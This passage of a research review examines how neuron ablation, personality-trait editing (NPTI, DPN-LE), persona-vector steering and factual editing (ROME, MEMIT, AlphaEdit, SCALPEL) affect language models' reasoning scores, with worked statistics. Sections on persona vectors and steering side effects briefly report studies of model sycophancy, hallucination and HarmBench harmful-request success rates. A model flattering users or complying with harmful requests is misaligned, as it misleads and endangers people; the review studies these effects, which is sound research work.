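Testing on GSM8K alone can miss damage to reasoning. Deleting nearly a quarter of the neurons barely lowered the model's GSM8K score, but its AIME score fell by 14 points on average, more than a quarter of its original value. The pattern also appears within MATH-500, where the model lost 10.5 points on the fifth of the problems that take the longest reasoning and none on the half that take the shortest.

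Solution length may not fully explain the difference. The problems with the longest solutions are also the hardest, and the unedited model solved about half of the AIME problems, which is the score at which a test is most sensitive. The study covers one model, and it removed far more neurons than a typical trait edit changes (NPTI changes about 5%). But it shows that a model can keep a stable GSM8K score while doing much worse on harder problems.

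An increase in the number of tokens is itself a useful warning sign. On GSM8K, the pruned model wrote twice as much to reach nearly the same accuracy, and most of the extra text was in answers it finished. *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction* (2025) also found that standard pruning often makes chains of thought longer and less reliable. A tight length limit would cut off some of these longer answers, which would then be scored as wrong, while under a generous limit the extra length would not affect the accuracy score. Researchers should therefore report both the limit and the average length.

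A good set of tests would therefore include GSM8K, a harder mathematics test and some coding problems, which are also sensitive to damage. It would also include tests that need little reasoning, such as recalling facts or judging grammar. If scores on these simpler tests fall just as far, the edit has harmed the model generally, not just its reasoning.

### What to put in a neuron's place

Zeroing a neuron removes its average contribution as well as whatever was specific to the current text, whereas mean ablation removes only the text-specific part. Hanna and colleagues point out that a drop in performance after zeroing could mean that the neuron mattered, or only that later layers received values they rarely receive in normal use. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which zeroes attention heads (the units that make up an attention block), therefore treats a large drop only as evidence that the model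 needs the head's whole output, including its average.

A neuron might have a mean activation of 5 and stay between 4.9 and 5.1 on every text. It would carry almost no information, but later layers would have adapted to its constant contribution. Zeroing it would remove that contribution and could ruin the model's GSM8K score. Mean ablation, which replaces the activation with its mean, would change it by at most 0.1 and have little or no effect. A researcher who only tried zeroing might wrongly conclude that the neuron helps compute arithmetic.

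Mean ablation can also create values that never occur naturally. If a neuron's activation is 0 on half of all tokens and 4 on the other half, its average is 2, a value the rest of the model never receives in normal use. Swapping in the neuron's value on another text avoids this, because the model does produce that value. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls this probably the most principled choice. It also notes that mean ablation gives the effect of the average activation, whereas repeated swapping gives the average of the effects. If a later layer responded to the square of this neuron's activation, mean ablation would give $2^2 = 4$, while swapping in 0 and 4 equally often would give an average of $(0 + 16)/2 = 8$.

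The results of both methods depend on which texts supply the replacement value. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that the methods delete only the information that varies across those texts and preserve whatever is constant. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on every mathematics problem and close to 0 elsewhere. Replacing it with its average over mathematics problems leaves it at 3, so the model's GSM8K score won't change even if the model needs the neuron for arithmetic. Replacing it with its average over ordinary text, which is close to 0, would test that much better.

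Replacing activations with values from other text can badly damage a model if that text is unsuitable. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama replaced the activations of a random half of the units in the attention blocks of Mistral 7B. The unedited model predicted the next token correctly 60% of the time. Accuracy fell to 50% with averages, 48% with zeros, and between 18% and 27% with values taken from random characters, random tokens or machine-written text. Each value taken from other text was realistic by itself, but together the values represented a different text from the one the model was reading. Most attention units have activations centred on zero, so zeroing MLP neurons may be riskier than zeroing attention units.

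No replacement value always does the least damage. In image-recognition networks, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that zeroing did significantly less damage than using the average. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes a method for finding the constant that hurts performance least, so that any remaining loss can't come from a badly chosen constant. An easier precaution is to run the experiment with more than one replacement value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats its main zero-ablation experiments with averages for this reason, and Roll and colleagues got similar patterns when they set weights to zero and to their averages.

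If someone plans to release a model with certain neurons zeroed, a drop in its GSM8K score is a problem for its users, whatever the cause. The cause matters when the drop is used as evidence that those neurons take part in reasoning.

### How much of a difference could be chance?

The unedited Llama model in Zheng and colleagues' experiments scored 75.36% on GSM8K, or 994 of the 1,319 questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating the questions as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar ones. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the score on such a sample and the score on the whole pool, is then

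$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.7536 \times 0.2464}{1319}} \approx 0.012$$

or about 1.2 percentage points. The difference between two independent runs with similar scores has a standard error $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, about 1.7 points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or 3.3 points. On this basis, a loss of 3 points could easily be chance.

Because the edited and unedited models answer the same questions, comparing them question by question is more precise. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947. The test depends only on the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Let $b$ be the number that only the unedited model gets right, and $c$ the number that only the edited model gets right.

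Here is an invented example. After an edit, the model fails 60 questions that it used to get right and solves 42 that it used to get wrong. Its score falls by $18/1319$, or 1.4 points, to 74.0%. The standard error of the difference is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{1}{1319}\sqrt{102 - \frac{18^2}{1319}} \approx 0.0076$$

which gives a 95% margin of 1.5 points, less than half the margin for independent runs. The true change could be anything from a gain of 0.1 points to a loss of 2.9. Because this range includes zero, a researcher could report "no significant drop" even though the edit may have cost the model nearly 3 points.

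Whether the drop counts as significant depends on whether the test is for a loss only or for a change in either direction. Kübler and colleagues test only for a loss. If each of the 102 changed questions were equally likely to be a loss or a gain, 60 or more losses would occur about 4.6% of the time. That is just below the usual 5% threshold, so the drop would count as significant under their test. The range of plausible losses is more informative than either result.

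The number of changed questions in this example is realistic. Singh collected 1,707 published comparisons between compressed models and their originals. On GSM8K, a typical pair differed on 7.7% of the questions, the same share as 102 out of 1,319. Across all the tests, 145 comparisons showed exactly the same score before and after compression, but in 128 of these the two models got different questions right.

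Some answers change even without an edit. Kübler and colleagues note that a model can answer the same question differently on different hardware, or when it processes the question alongside different ones, even at the setting that should make it fully predictable. They cite deviations of up to 9% for reasoning models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that randomness in a model's answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. Running the unedited model twice shows how large this effect is, and averaging several answers per question reduces it. In Miller's example, averaging four answers per question halves the variance (the square of the standard error), and no number of answers could cut it by more than two-thirds.

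### Showing that there was no damage

A small enough test will almost never detect a significant drop in reasoning, so the absence of one doesn't show that an edit did no harm. In equivalence testing, the researcher first states a margin, the largest difference that would be unimportant in practice, and then has to show that the true difference is smaller. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) advises basing the margin on something concrete, such as the known noise in the measurement, rather than on a round number.

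The usual procedure is to run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a loss as large as the margin and the other to rule out a gain that large. With a 5% error rate for each, both tests succeed when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. In the invented example, that interval runs from a loss of 0.1 points to a loss of 2.6, so the edited model counts as equivalent to the original within 3 points but not within 2. If an edit only has to avoid harm, ruling out the loss is enough. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test.

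These tests need many questions. If the models disagree on a share $p_d$ of the questions and the margin is $m$, Singh's formula for the number required is

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 0.842)\sqrt{p_d}}{m}\right)^2$$

For the typical disagreement on GSM8K and a margin of 2 points, this comes to 1,184 questions, slightly fewer than the test has. If the models are truly equal, that many questions gives an 80% chance of ruling out a 2-point loss. Singh gives 1,184 as the number for an 80% chance of showing equivalence, but equivalence also requires ruling out a 2-point gain. The chance of ruling out both is only about 60%, and raising it to 80% would take about 1,640 questions. A margin of 1 point needs four times as many questions as a margin of 2.

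Researchers seldom meet this standard. Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed model was as good as its original and found that none came with a margin set in advance or the question-by-question results that an outsider would need to check the claim.

The tests most sensitive to damage are also the least suited to showing that there was none. The two AIME tests have only 60 problems in total. Jing and colleagues collected 16 answers to each problem, and the statistics they report imply a standard error of about 2.2 points for the change in score. Even if an edited model had scored exactly the same as the original, they could have ruled out only losses of more than about 3.5 points.

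## What happens to reasoning when a personality trait is edited?

The most direct evidence comes from tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Zheng and colleagues raised and lowered each Big Five trait with NPTI, which changes about 20,000 neurons per trait, and tested the edited models on GSM8K. They repeated the test with two versions of their own method, DPN-LE. The table shows the change in score after each edit, in percentage points, from the unedited model's 75.36%.

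| Edit | NPTI | DPN-LE | DPN-LE, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness raised | −17.6 | −15.6 | −8.5 |
| Openness lowered | −66.0 | −5.0 | −5.0 |
| Conscientiousness raised | −5.2 | −5.4 | −6.1 |
| Conscientiousness lowered | −29.3 | −1.7 | −1.4 |
| Extraversion raised | −14.6 | −6.0 | −4.2 |
| Extraversion lowered | −60.3 | −13.2 | −17.9 |
| Agreeableness raised | −15.1 | −5.8 | −5.2 |
| Agreeableness lowered | −33.2 | +1.1 | +0.4 |
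| Neuroticism raised | −27.6 | −18.8 | −11.4 |
| Neuroticism lowered | −15.1 | −7.0 | −5.8 |
| **Average, raised** | −16.0 | −10.3 | −7.1 |
| **Average, lowered** | −40.8 | −5.1 | −5.9 |

NPTI seriously damaged the model's reasoning. After it lowered openness, the model solved only about one problem in eleven. Even the smallest drop in accuracy, 5.2 points, is larger than the margin of error for two independent runs.

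Scores on two question-answering tests changed much less. On TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, the unedited model got 66.4% of answers exactly right. NPTI lowered that share by 5.1 points when it raised traits and by 6.5 points when it lowered them. On HotpotQA, which was too hard for this model to show much damage, the average changes were +0.5 and −1.5 points, respectively.

Compounding errors could explain why NPTI reduced mathematics scores more than recall, but they don't explain DPN-LE's results. Lowering traits with NPTI cut TriviaQA success by about 10% of its original value. If it did the same to every step of an eight-step problem, 44% of the original success would remain, close to the 46% that remained on GSM8K. When DPN-LE lowered traits, TriviaQA fell by 8.2 points, more than with NPTI, but GSM8K fell by only 5.1 points, so the two methods seem to damage the model in different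 ways.

### Raising a trait and lowering it

Removing a trait means lowering it, and NPTI did the most harm when it lowered traits. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a chat model is already in a "positive state", so raising a trait amplifies the model's usual way of responding, while lowering one inhibits it.

Neuroticism is the exception that supports this idea. Raising it lowered reasoning scores more than reducing it did, and because a chat model is normally calm, raising neuroticism moves it away from its usual manner. The five NPTI edits that make the model less open, conscientious, extraverted, agreeable or calm lowered scores by 43 points on average, while the five that strengthen those traits lowered them by 13.5.

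The size of the edit may matter too. When NPTI lowers a trait, the reasoning loss is larger for traits with more neurons listed by Zheng and colleagues for that direction. Openness has the most neurons and the largest loss (31,790 neurons), followed on both measures by extraversion (24,519), agreeableness (21,083), conscientiousness (16,997) and neuroticism (16,313). With only five traits, the two rankings would match exactly by chance once in 120 times. They don't match when NPTI raises traits, mainly because raising neuroticism reduced reasoning so much.

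NPTI also changes each neuron a lot. For a neuron that favours the intended direction, Deng and colleagues replace the gate value $g_j$ with

$$\tilde{g}_j = g_j + \gamma\, a_j f(\delta_j), \qquad f(\delta_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(|\delta_j| - 0.15)}}$$

where $a_j$ is a high value for that neuron, one that it exceeds on only 5% of tokens, and $\delta_j$ is the difference in how often the gate is positive. The example neuron from earlier, with $\delta_j = 0.12$, has $f \approx 0.43$. At the strength $\gamma = 1.4$ that Zheng and colleagues used, the edit adds about 60% of $a_j$ to the gate on every token, including every token of a mathematics solution.

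That strength was probably too high for openness. Deng and colleagues give 1.4 as their general setting, but for openness they plotted only strengths from 0.4 to 0.9 and chose one in that range. The 66-point loss may therefore exaggerate how much NPTI harms reasoning when tuned for openness. This objection doesn't apply to extraversion, where their range was 0.9 to 1.5 and the loss was still 60 points.

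Deng and colleagues chose how strongly to edit the neurons by looking at personality and fluency. They wrote that their approach preserves the model's capabilities, but they did not report a reasoning test.

### Editing fewer neurons

DPN-LE's stricter selection leaves about 1,400 neurons per trait, 97% fewer than NPTI selects. DPN-LE edits only the last 20 of the model's 32 layers, and the selected neurons make up roughly 0.5% of the neurons in those layers. The weighted version multiplies each neuron's change by a factor between 0.75 and 1, which is higher for neurons that more reliably distinguish the two kinds of prompt.

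With the weighted version, the average GSM8K losses are much smaller, at 7.1 points for raising a trait and 5.9 for lowering one. Two edits still reduced scores considerably, by 17.9 points for lowering extraversion and 11.4 for raising neuroticism.

The weighted version's advantage over the plain one may come mostly from making a weaker edit, rather than from favouring better neurons. If its factors are spread evenly, its edit is about 12% weaker on average, which is like reducing the strength from 0.8 to 0.7. The plain version scored 7.32 for personality at a strength of 0.5 and 8.02 at 0.8, so it would score about 7.8 at 0.7, close to the weighted version's 7.84. A weaker edit doesn't always do less harm, though, as the weighted version lost more than the plain one when it lowered extraversion.

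Lowering agreeableness looks like the best case, since neither version lowered the GSM8K score. But Zheng and colleagues don't report how far agreeableness fell, so we can't tell whether the edit removed the trait without harming reasoning. Their personality score for agreeableness at this strength was 7.76, which is the sum of two ratings out of 5. One rates how well the model shows the trait after an edit to raise it, and the other rates how well it shows the opposite after an edit to lower it.

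Since the two ratings add up to 7.76 and the first can't exceed 5, the second must be at least 2.76, on a scale where 5 is thoroughly disagreeable. If the first was 4.5, the second was about 3.3, close to the middle of the scale. The edit probably made the model less agreeable without making it disagreeable. It also lowered the plain version's TriviaQA score by 8.0 points.

(The TriviaQA figures need some caution. The unedited model's exact-match score is higher than its F1 score, which gives credit for partly correct answers. Under the usual definitions that is impossible, so the two scores must follow different matching rules.)

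### Better neurons or a weaker push?

Some of DPN-LE's advantage may come from a weaker edit rather than a better choice of neurons. At the strength used for the GSM8K tests, DPN-LE's average personality score was 8.02, compared with 9.43 for NPTI.

The gap between DPN-LE and NPTI is wider than it looks, because an unedited model should score about 6, not zero. The score adds the model's ratings for a trait and its opposite, so a model that rates 4 for agreeableness should rate about 2 for disagreeableness. Zheng and colleagues' unedited Qwen model scored between 5.96 and 6.04 on every trait. They give no such figure for Llama, but if it also starts at 6, DPN-LE moved the score by 2.0 points and NPTI by 3.4.

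Dividing the average GSM8K loss by this change in personality gives 3.8 GSM8K points lost per point of personality change for DPN-LE and 8.3 for NPTI. DPN-LE still appears to do less than half as much damage for the same change. But this calculation assumes that damage grows in proportion to the change in personality, and the fluency ratings suggest that it doesn't.

| DPN-LE strength | Personality score | Fluency score |
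|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.32 | 9.98 |
| 0.8 | 8.02 | 9.85 |
| 1.0 | 8.59 | 9.33 |
| 1.2 | 8.85 | 8.17 |
| 1.5 | 8.49 | 5.42 |

Fluency barely changes up to an editing strength of 0.8 and then collapses. GSM8K accuracy could well collapse too at higher strengths, or even before fluency does, since NPTI ruined it while leaving fluency at 9.86.

Zheng and colleagues measured GSM8K at an edit strength of 0.8, but the strengths that gave the best personality scores for lowering each trait were higher, from 1.0 to 1.5. For raising extraversion, neuroticism and openness, the best strength was 0.8 itself. The small GSM8K losses for lowering therefore come from edits weaker than the method's best settings, while some of the losses for raising come from edits at the best strength. This may be why DPN-LE, unlike NPTI, seems to do more harm when it raises traits than when it lowers them.

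DPN-LE and NPTI can be compared more fairly on neuroticism and openness, because at their best settings their personality scores are almost equal for both traits (9.93 and 9.92 for neuroticism, 8.58 and 8.50 for openness). Raising neuroticism lowered the GSM8K score by 18.8 points with DPN-LE and 27.6 with NPTI. Raising openness lowered it by 15.6 and 17.6 points, a difference small enough to be chance. These comparisons are imperfect, since the personality scores combine results from raising and lowering each trait, and NPTI's openness edit was probably too strong. Still, DPN-LE's advantages of 9 and 2 points are far smaller than its average advantage of 36 points when traits are lowered.

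Some evidence suggests that the choice of neurons also matters. Editing 3% of neurons at a strength of 1.0 gave a personality score of 8.68 and a fluency of 7.78. Editing 0.5% would reach the same personality score at a strength of about 1.07, with a fluency of about 8.9. Editing the smaller set therefore does less harm to fluency for the same change in personality.

From these numbers, I think better selection explains part of the gain and a weaker edit explains a good deal of it, especially when lowering the trait.

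To separate the two, one could measure performance on GSM8K with DPN-LE at the strengths that work best for lowering a trait, and with NPTI weakened until its personality score fell to 8.0. Editing randomly chosen neurons as a control would show whether the choice of neurons matters.

### Shared neurons or a change of manner?

Zheng and colleagues hypothesize that the two worst losses, for extraversion and neuroticism, occurred because these traits share some neurons with reasoning. They argue that extraversion involves social cognition and communication, and that neuroticism involves emotional processing and responses to stress. To test the hypothesis, they would have to find the neurons that GSM8K performance depends on, check how many are also personality neurons, and see whether leaving those out of the edit protects the score. They suggest something like this for future work.

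The DPN-LE results show that overlap between trait and reasoning neurons can't fully explain the loss of reasoning ability. DPN-LE edits the same neurons whether it raises or lowers a trait, and it changes each one by the same amount in opposite directions. Yet with the weighted version, reasoning scores fell 4.2 points when extraversion was raised and 17.9 points when it was lowered. The direction of the change clearly matters, though shared neurons might still be involved if reducing their activity harms reasoning more than increasing it does.

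The personality itself may also lower the score, because a score depends on how a model tends to behave as well as on what it can do. In Zheng and colleagues' example, a model with lowered agreeableness answers a question about a conflict at work with "Ugh, really?" and suggests telling the colleagues to deal with it. Such a model might answer a mathematics problem without working through it. An introverted model might write too little, and a neurotic one might express doubt about a correct result.

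Prompting could help to test whether the loss in reasoning comes from the personality or from the edit itself. Zheng and colleagues also induced personalities by describing them in the prompt, which gave an average personality score of 9.35 without changing any neurons, but they report no GSM8K scores for the prompted models. If a prompt for introversion lowered the GSM8K score by 15 points, most of the loss from editing would be due to the personality. If the score didn't fall, the edit itself would have caused the loss.

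### Persona vectors

Steering can change a trait without selecting neurons. In 2025, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily) and hallucination. To build one, researchers instruct the model to show the trait in one set of answers and avoid it in another, then average and subtract the activations as described earlier for steering.

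The method depends on the model producing answers that show the trait. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tested two models. One refused to write any "evil" answers, so they had to take the "evil" vector from a further-trained copy of it. They also found that adding a vector hardly changes traits a model already shows strongly and most affects traits that its usual manner excludes. This fits the milder effects of pushing Llama further towards its default personality.

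Subtracting a persona vector at run time can make a model less accurate. In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (2025), Chen and Arditi taught a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended. Its accuracy on these facts rose from about 6% to 93%, but it also began to hallucinate more. Subtracting enough of the hallucination vector to undo the increase in hallucination reduced accuracy on the new facts to 37% and substantially lowered the MMLU score. Some of the accuracy may have been lost because steering a model away from uncertain claims might also keep it from stating facts it has only just learned.

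Chen and Arditi got better results with what they call preventative steering, which adds the vector during the further training and removes it afterwards. Suppose the training data would push the model 3 units towards hallucination. If the vector already supplies those 3 units, training does not need to change the weights in that direction, and removing the vector then removes the 3 units. With this method, hallucination returned to its original level, while accuracy on the new facts stayed at 79% and MMLU was unaffected.

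By the same arithmetic, the method could remove a trait that a model already has. If the data don't push the model toward the trait and the vector adds 1 unit of it, training should move the weights by −1 to compensate, leaving less of the trait than before. When Chen and Arditi trained on ordinary medical answers with the vector added, sycophancy and hallucination fell from their original levels to about zero, with a negligible change in MMLU score.

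### Side effects that capability tests miss

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* that support for preventative steering came only from capability tests. They trained three models on data that showed sycophancy or hallucination, added the matching persona vector at various strengths, and then tested whether the models still refused harmful requests.

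Within any series of steering strengths, MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points and the answers stayed coherent, but refusals changed a great deal. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, steering against hallucination cut the share of requests that succeeded from 61% to 22% in a Llama model, from 72% to 4% in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and from 91% to 6% in a larger Qwen model. Hallucination scores fell much less and stayed at 70% or above in all three models.

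In these cases the side effect made the models safer. The training data had weakened their refusals, so steering may mostly have counteracted that. Steering against sycophancy had smaller and less consistent effects. In the Llama model, the share of HarmBench requests that succeeded rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while unsafe compliance on another test fell slightly.

Tang and colleagues ran each setting once and give no margins of error, so the small changes could be noise. They also steered only one layer, whereas Chen and Arditi steered all of them, which may be why hallucination fell so little. The drops of 39 to 85 points on HarmBench are too large to dismiss for either reason, and they show that an edit can preserve MMLU scores while changing other behaviour unintentionally.

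### Steering and multi-step problems

Unlike these two studies, *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) tested multi-step reasoning. Raj used steering to strengthen and weaken seven behaviours, including sycophancy and hallucination, in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each behaviour, Raj chose the most effective steering strength that appeared to lower scores by no more than 3 points on any of three multiple-choice tests: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation of a text).

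At these supposedly safe strengths, GSM8K accuracy still fell by 10.2 points on average. Raj used only 64 GSM8K questions, so each question is worth 1.6 points. Only 14 of the 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction showed a clear drop on their own. The average is stronger evidence than any single combination, although all 56 were tested on the same 64 questions.

Steering also didn't reliably lower the traits in free text. Subtracting the sycophancy direction reduced sycophancy from 2.29 to 1.35 on a scale from 0 to 4, as rated by another language model. Subtracting the hallucination direction raised hallucination from 1.86 to about 2.08, and so did adding it. Someone who tested the subtraction only with multiple-choice questions could have weakened the model's reasoning without reducing hallucination in its free text.

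Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, found one reason MMLU can miss this kind of damage. They steered only the most recent token at each step, so a multiple-choice answer, which takes one step, was steered once, while a written solution was steered hundreds of times. MMLU scores stayed flat at every strength they tried, but fell from 80% to 36% when they steered all the tokens of the question instead.

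One result seems to contradict the NPTI losses. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) steered the Big Five traits in both directions in the same Llama-3-8B-Instruct model and found that general abilities held up. But they measured these abilities with MMLU and ARC-Challenge, two of the tests on which Raj preserved performance while GSM8K scores fell.

Some steering methods seem to do little harm to reasoning. Strong steering with the method in *CircuitSteer* (2026), which acts on several layers at once, lowered a Llama model's GSM8K score from 82.4% to 80.0% and its MMLU score from 67.2% to 64.1%. The method in *The Assistant Axis* (2026) limits how far activations can move along a direction associated with the model's default persona. It cut harmful responses to persona-based attacks by about 60% in models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, with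 little or no loss on four tests that included 1,000 GSM8K problems. The researchers used those same tests to choose the best setting, so the result may be somewhat too favorable. One advantage of a limit over adding a fixed vector is that it changes nothing on tokens where the activations stay within it.

Reasoning before answering may reduce the damage, too. *TrustMI* (2026) steered how much a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model trusts its users and measured how well it did on harmless multi-step tasks. Steering lowered the score by 14.6 points when the model acted directly and by 5.0 when it reasoned first. However, the steering did not apply to the reasoning itself, so the model could plan without it.

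*Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) steered the chain of thought by applying persona directions for stages of problem solving, such as planning and verifying, at chosen points in the reasoning. Accuracy improved in three models and fell substantially in a fourth.

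## Do factual edits and unlearning leave reasoning intact?

A single fact, such as who runs a company, is a much smaller target than a personality trait, so it should be among the easiest things to change without harming a model's reasoning. With most methods, a few factual edits do little harm, but the damage grows as edits accumulate. Unlearning often seems to spare other abilities, though sometimes only because it removed very little.

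### How ROME and MEMIT rewrite a fact

Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced ROME in 2022 and MEMIT in 2023. Both are locate-and-edit methods, which find the MLP layers that matter most for recalling a fact and change the weights there. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of editing a model that names Google as the company Tim Cook runs so that it answers "Apple" instead.

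ROME treats one MLP layer as a lookup table. The neurons' activations at the end of the name "Tim Cook" act as the key, and the vector that the layer then adds to the residual stream acts as the stored value. If $V$ is the matrix whose columns are the neurons' output vectors $v_j$, the layer's output is $m = Vs$, where $s$ is the list of activations. Call the activations for "Tim Cook" $k$. ROME first searches for an output $m^*$ that would make the model answer "Apple". It then changes the output vectors so that $k$ produces $m^*$:

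$$V_{\text{new}} = V + \frac{d\,u^{\top}}{u \cdot k}, \qquad d = m^* - Vk$$

Here $d$ is the change needed in the output, and $u$ is $k$ adjusted to avoid activation patterns common in ordinary text. The edit changes neuron $j$'s output vector by $d$ times $u_j/(u \cdot k)$, so it alters neurons across the whole layer, most of them slightly.

Those neurons are also active on other texts. For a text with activations $s$, the layer's output changes by

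$$d \times \frac{u \cdot s}{u \cdot k}$$

Suppose a layer has two neurons and $k = (2, 1)$. Without the adjustment, $u = k$. A text with activations $s = (1, -2)$ is unaffected, because $u \cdot s = 0$. A text with $s = (1, -1)$ receives a fifth of the change meant for Tim Cook, because $u \cdot s = 1$ and $u \cdot k = 5$.

MEMIT spreads the change over several layers and can write many facts at once. It balances storing the new facts against preserving the outputs for ordinary text.

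One edit's small side effect does little harm, but the side effects of many edits accumulate. Suppose each edit shifts the layer's output on a mathematics problem by 1% of its length. Then 100 edits move the output by about 10% if the shifts point in unrelated directions, and by 100% if they all point the same way. Each new edit also starts from a model that earlier edits have altered.

### The damage from repeated edits

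Two studies from 2024 measured this accumulation. In *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) applied four editing methods to three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They tested the edited models on eight tasks: maths word problems (GSM8K), judging whether one sentence follows from another, two kinds of question answering, dialogue, summarisation, finding names in text, and judging whether a review is positive.

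With ROME, scores fluctuated and tended to fall as the number of edits grew. KN, the closest of the four methods to neuron editing, performed worst. It uses gradients to find the neurons linked to a fact and then changes their weights. A single KN edit changed less than 1% of the parameters but reduced a 7-billion-parameter Llama model's scores to nearly zero on all eight tasks. Limiting an edit to a few neurons therefore doesn't protect the model if the edit changes those neurons too much.

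Gu and colleagues blame the size of the accumulated weight changes. They measured these for ROME on GPT-2 XL, the smallest of their models:

| Number of edits | Sum of all weight changes | Weights changed by more than 17.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,079 | 10.0% |
| 5 | 27,072 | 28.9% |
| 10 | 52,245 | 46.2% |
| 15 | 63,248 | 52.2% |

Fifteen edits changed the weights about seven times as much as one edit did, so the changes only partly cancelled out. The researchers think the model overfits to the new facts, so it recalls them well but does worse at everything else.

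Their remedy, RECT, keeps only the weight changes that are largest relative to the original weight, $|\Delta W / W|$ (for example, the top 40%), and sets the rest to zero. If an edit would raise one weight from 2.0 to 2.1 and another from 0.10 to 0.13, RECT ranks the second change higher because it is 30% of the original weight, compared with 5% for the first, even though it is smaller in absolute terms.

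When RECT kept 40% of the changes, it preserved more than 94% of the edits' success, including on reworded questions. Keeping only 20% could weaken the edits. RECT preserved more of GPT-2 XL's ability on most tasks tested, such as summarisation and question answering, but judging reviews remained a problem. Gu and colleagues leave open whether RECT would still work after many more edits.

Li and colleagues tested more methods and much longer sequences of edits. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, most methods preserved general abilities for fewer than 20 edits. KN ruined the model in fewer than ten. ROME did considerable harm beyond 20, while PMET, a relative of MEMIT, left scores almost unchanged after hundreds. (Their account of a fourth method, MEND, is inconsistent: the text lists it among the methods that degrade the model, while the captions to the graphs describe it as one of the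 safest.)

Li and colleagues then made 10,000 edits in sequence with ROME, MEMIT and PMET. The edited models answered every prompt with an empty string or random characters, which they call the "muting effect".

Models trained to follow instructions lost ability more slowly than their base versions, most clearly with MEMIT. To study the effect of size, Li and colleagues edited six models from one family, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Larger models deteriorated more slowly under ROME, but size made little difference with MEMIT. A result from a small model may therefore overstate the harm ROME would do to a large one, but this doesn't apply to every method.

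Li and colleagues also found that edits harmed all the abilities they tested roughly equally, from general knowledge to math on GSM8K. NPTI's personality edits, by contrast, lowered GSM8K scores far more than scores for factual recall. Equal losses suggest general damage to the model rather than a special link between the edited facts and reasoning. However, GSM8K was a poor test for models of this generation. Meta reported that the unedited 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 scored about 15%, which leaves little room to see a loss.

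### Restricting edits to unused directions

Newer methods try to prevent the leaks instead of trimming the edit afterwards. AlphaEdit, which Junfeng Fang and colleagues introduced in late 2024, changes the weights only along directions that a sample of other knowledge does not use. If $\Delta V$ is the original edit, the method applies $\Delta V P$, where the matrix $P$ turns the activations $s$ of every protected text into zero. Then

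$$(V + \Delta V P)\,s = Vs$$

and the layer's output on the protected text stays exactly the same. Because nothing else in the model has changed, neither does the model's answer.

In the two-neuron example, suppose we want to protect the text with activations (1, −1). The edit can use $u = (1, 1)$ instead of (2, 1). Then $u \cdot s = 0$ for the protected text and $u \cdot k = 3$ for Tim Cook, so the edit still works for Tim Cook after division by 3. But the text with activations (1, −2), which the ordinary edit didn't affect, has $u \cdot s = -1$ and receives one third of the change in the opposite direction.

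Real layers have thousands of neurons, so an edit can protect many texts at once, but not an unlimited number. Across a large and varied sample, almost every direction is used a little, so in practice a method has to treat rarely used directions as unused. The guarantee also covers only activations like those in the sample. If the sample consists of encyclopedia sentences, the edit may still affect a long calculation. Including worked mathematics solutions in the sample would protect reasoning more directly, and a GSM8K test after thousands of edits would show whether the protection held.

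### Removing an ability with a low-rank change

Traits and abilities are much broader than single facts, and no list of facts captures them. Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, removed whole abilities by training a small addition to the weights. They added it to the attention and MLP blocks, where each original weight matrix $W_0$ turns an input $x$ into

$$h = W_0 x + \frac{\alpha}{r} B A x$$

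Training changes only $A$ and $B$, not the original weights. Fu and colleagues set the rank of the change, $r$, to 2, so $A$ reduces the input to two numbers. $B$ multiplies each number by a learned vector and adds the results, much as two extra neurons would. The factor $\alpha$, set to 16, scales the change.

Training narrows the gap between the probabilities of a correct and an incorrect answer. If a prompt asks for the French for "hello", the aim is to make "adios" as likely as "bonjour". Meanwhile, a penalty discourages the addition from doing anything on general text:

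$$L_{\text{text}} = \text{average of } \left\lVert \frac{\alpha}{r} B A x \right\rVert^2$$

where the average is over samples of that text and over layers. Two further penalties keep the matrices small and push many of their entries towards zero. The method therefore looks for a change that is active on, say, translation questions and nearly inactive elsewhere.

Fu and colleagues removed five abilities, one at a time, from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. One was indirect object identification, or working out from a sentence who received something. They then measured the model's perplexity and its average score across 24 kinds of task.

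| Ability targeted | Drop in accuracy (points) | Perplexity (11.1 before) | Average on 24 tasks (50% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 20 | 11.2 | 49% |
| Common sense | 21 | 11.2 | 47% |
| Indirect objects | 43 | 11.2 | 49% |
| Moral reasoning | 28 | 11.1 | 50% |
| Analogical reasoning | 20 | 11.1 | 48% |

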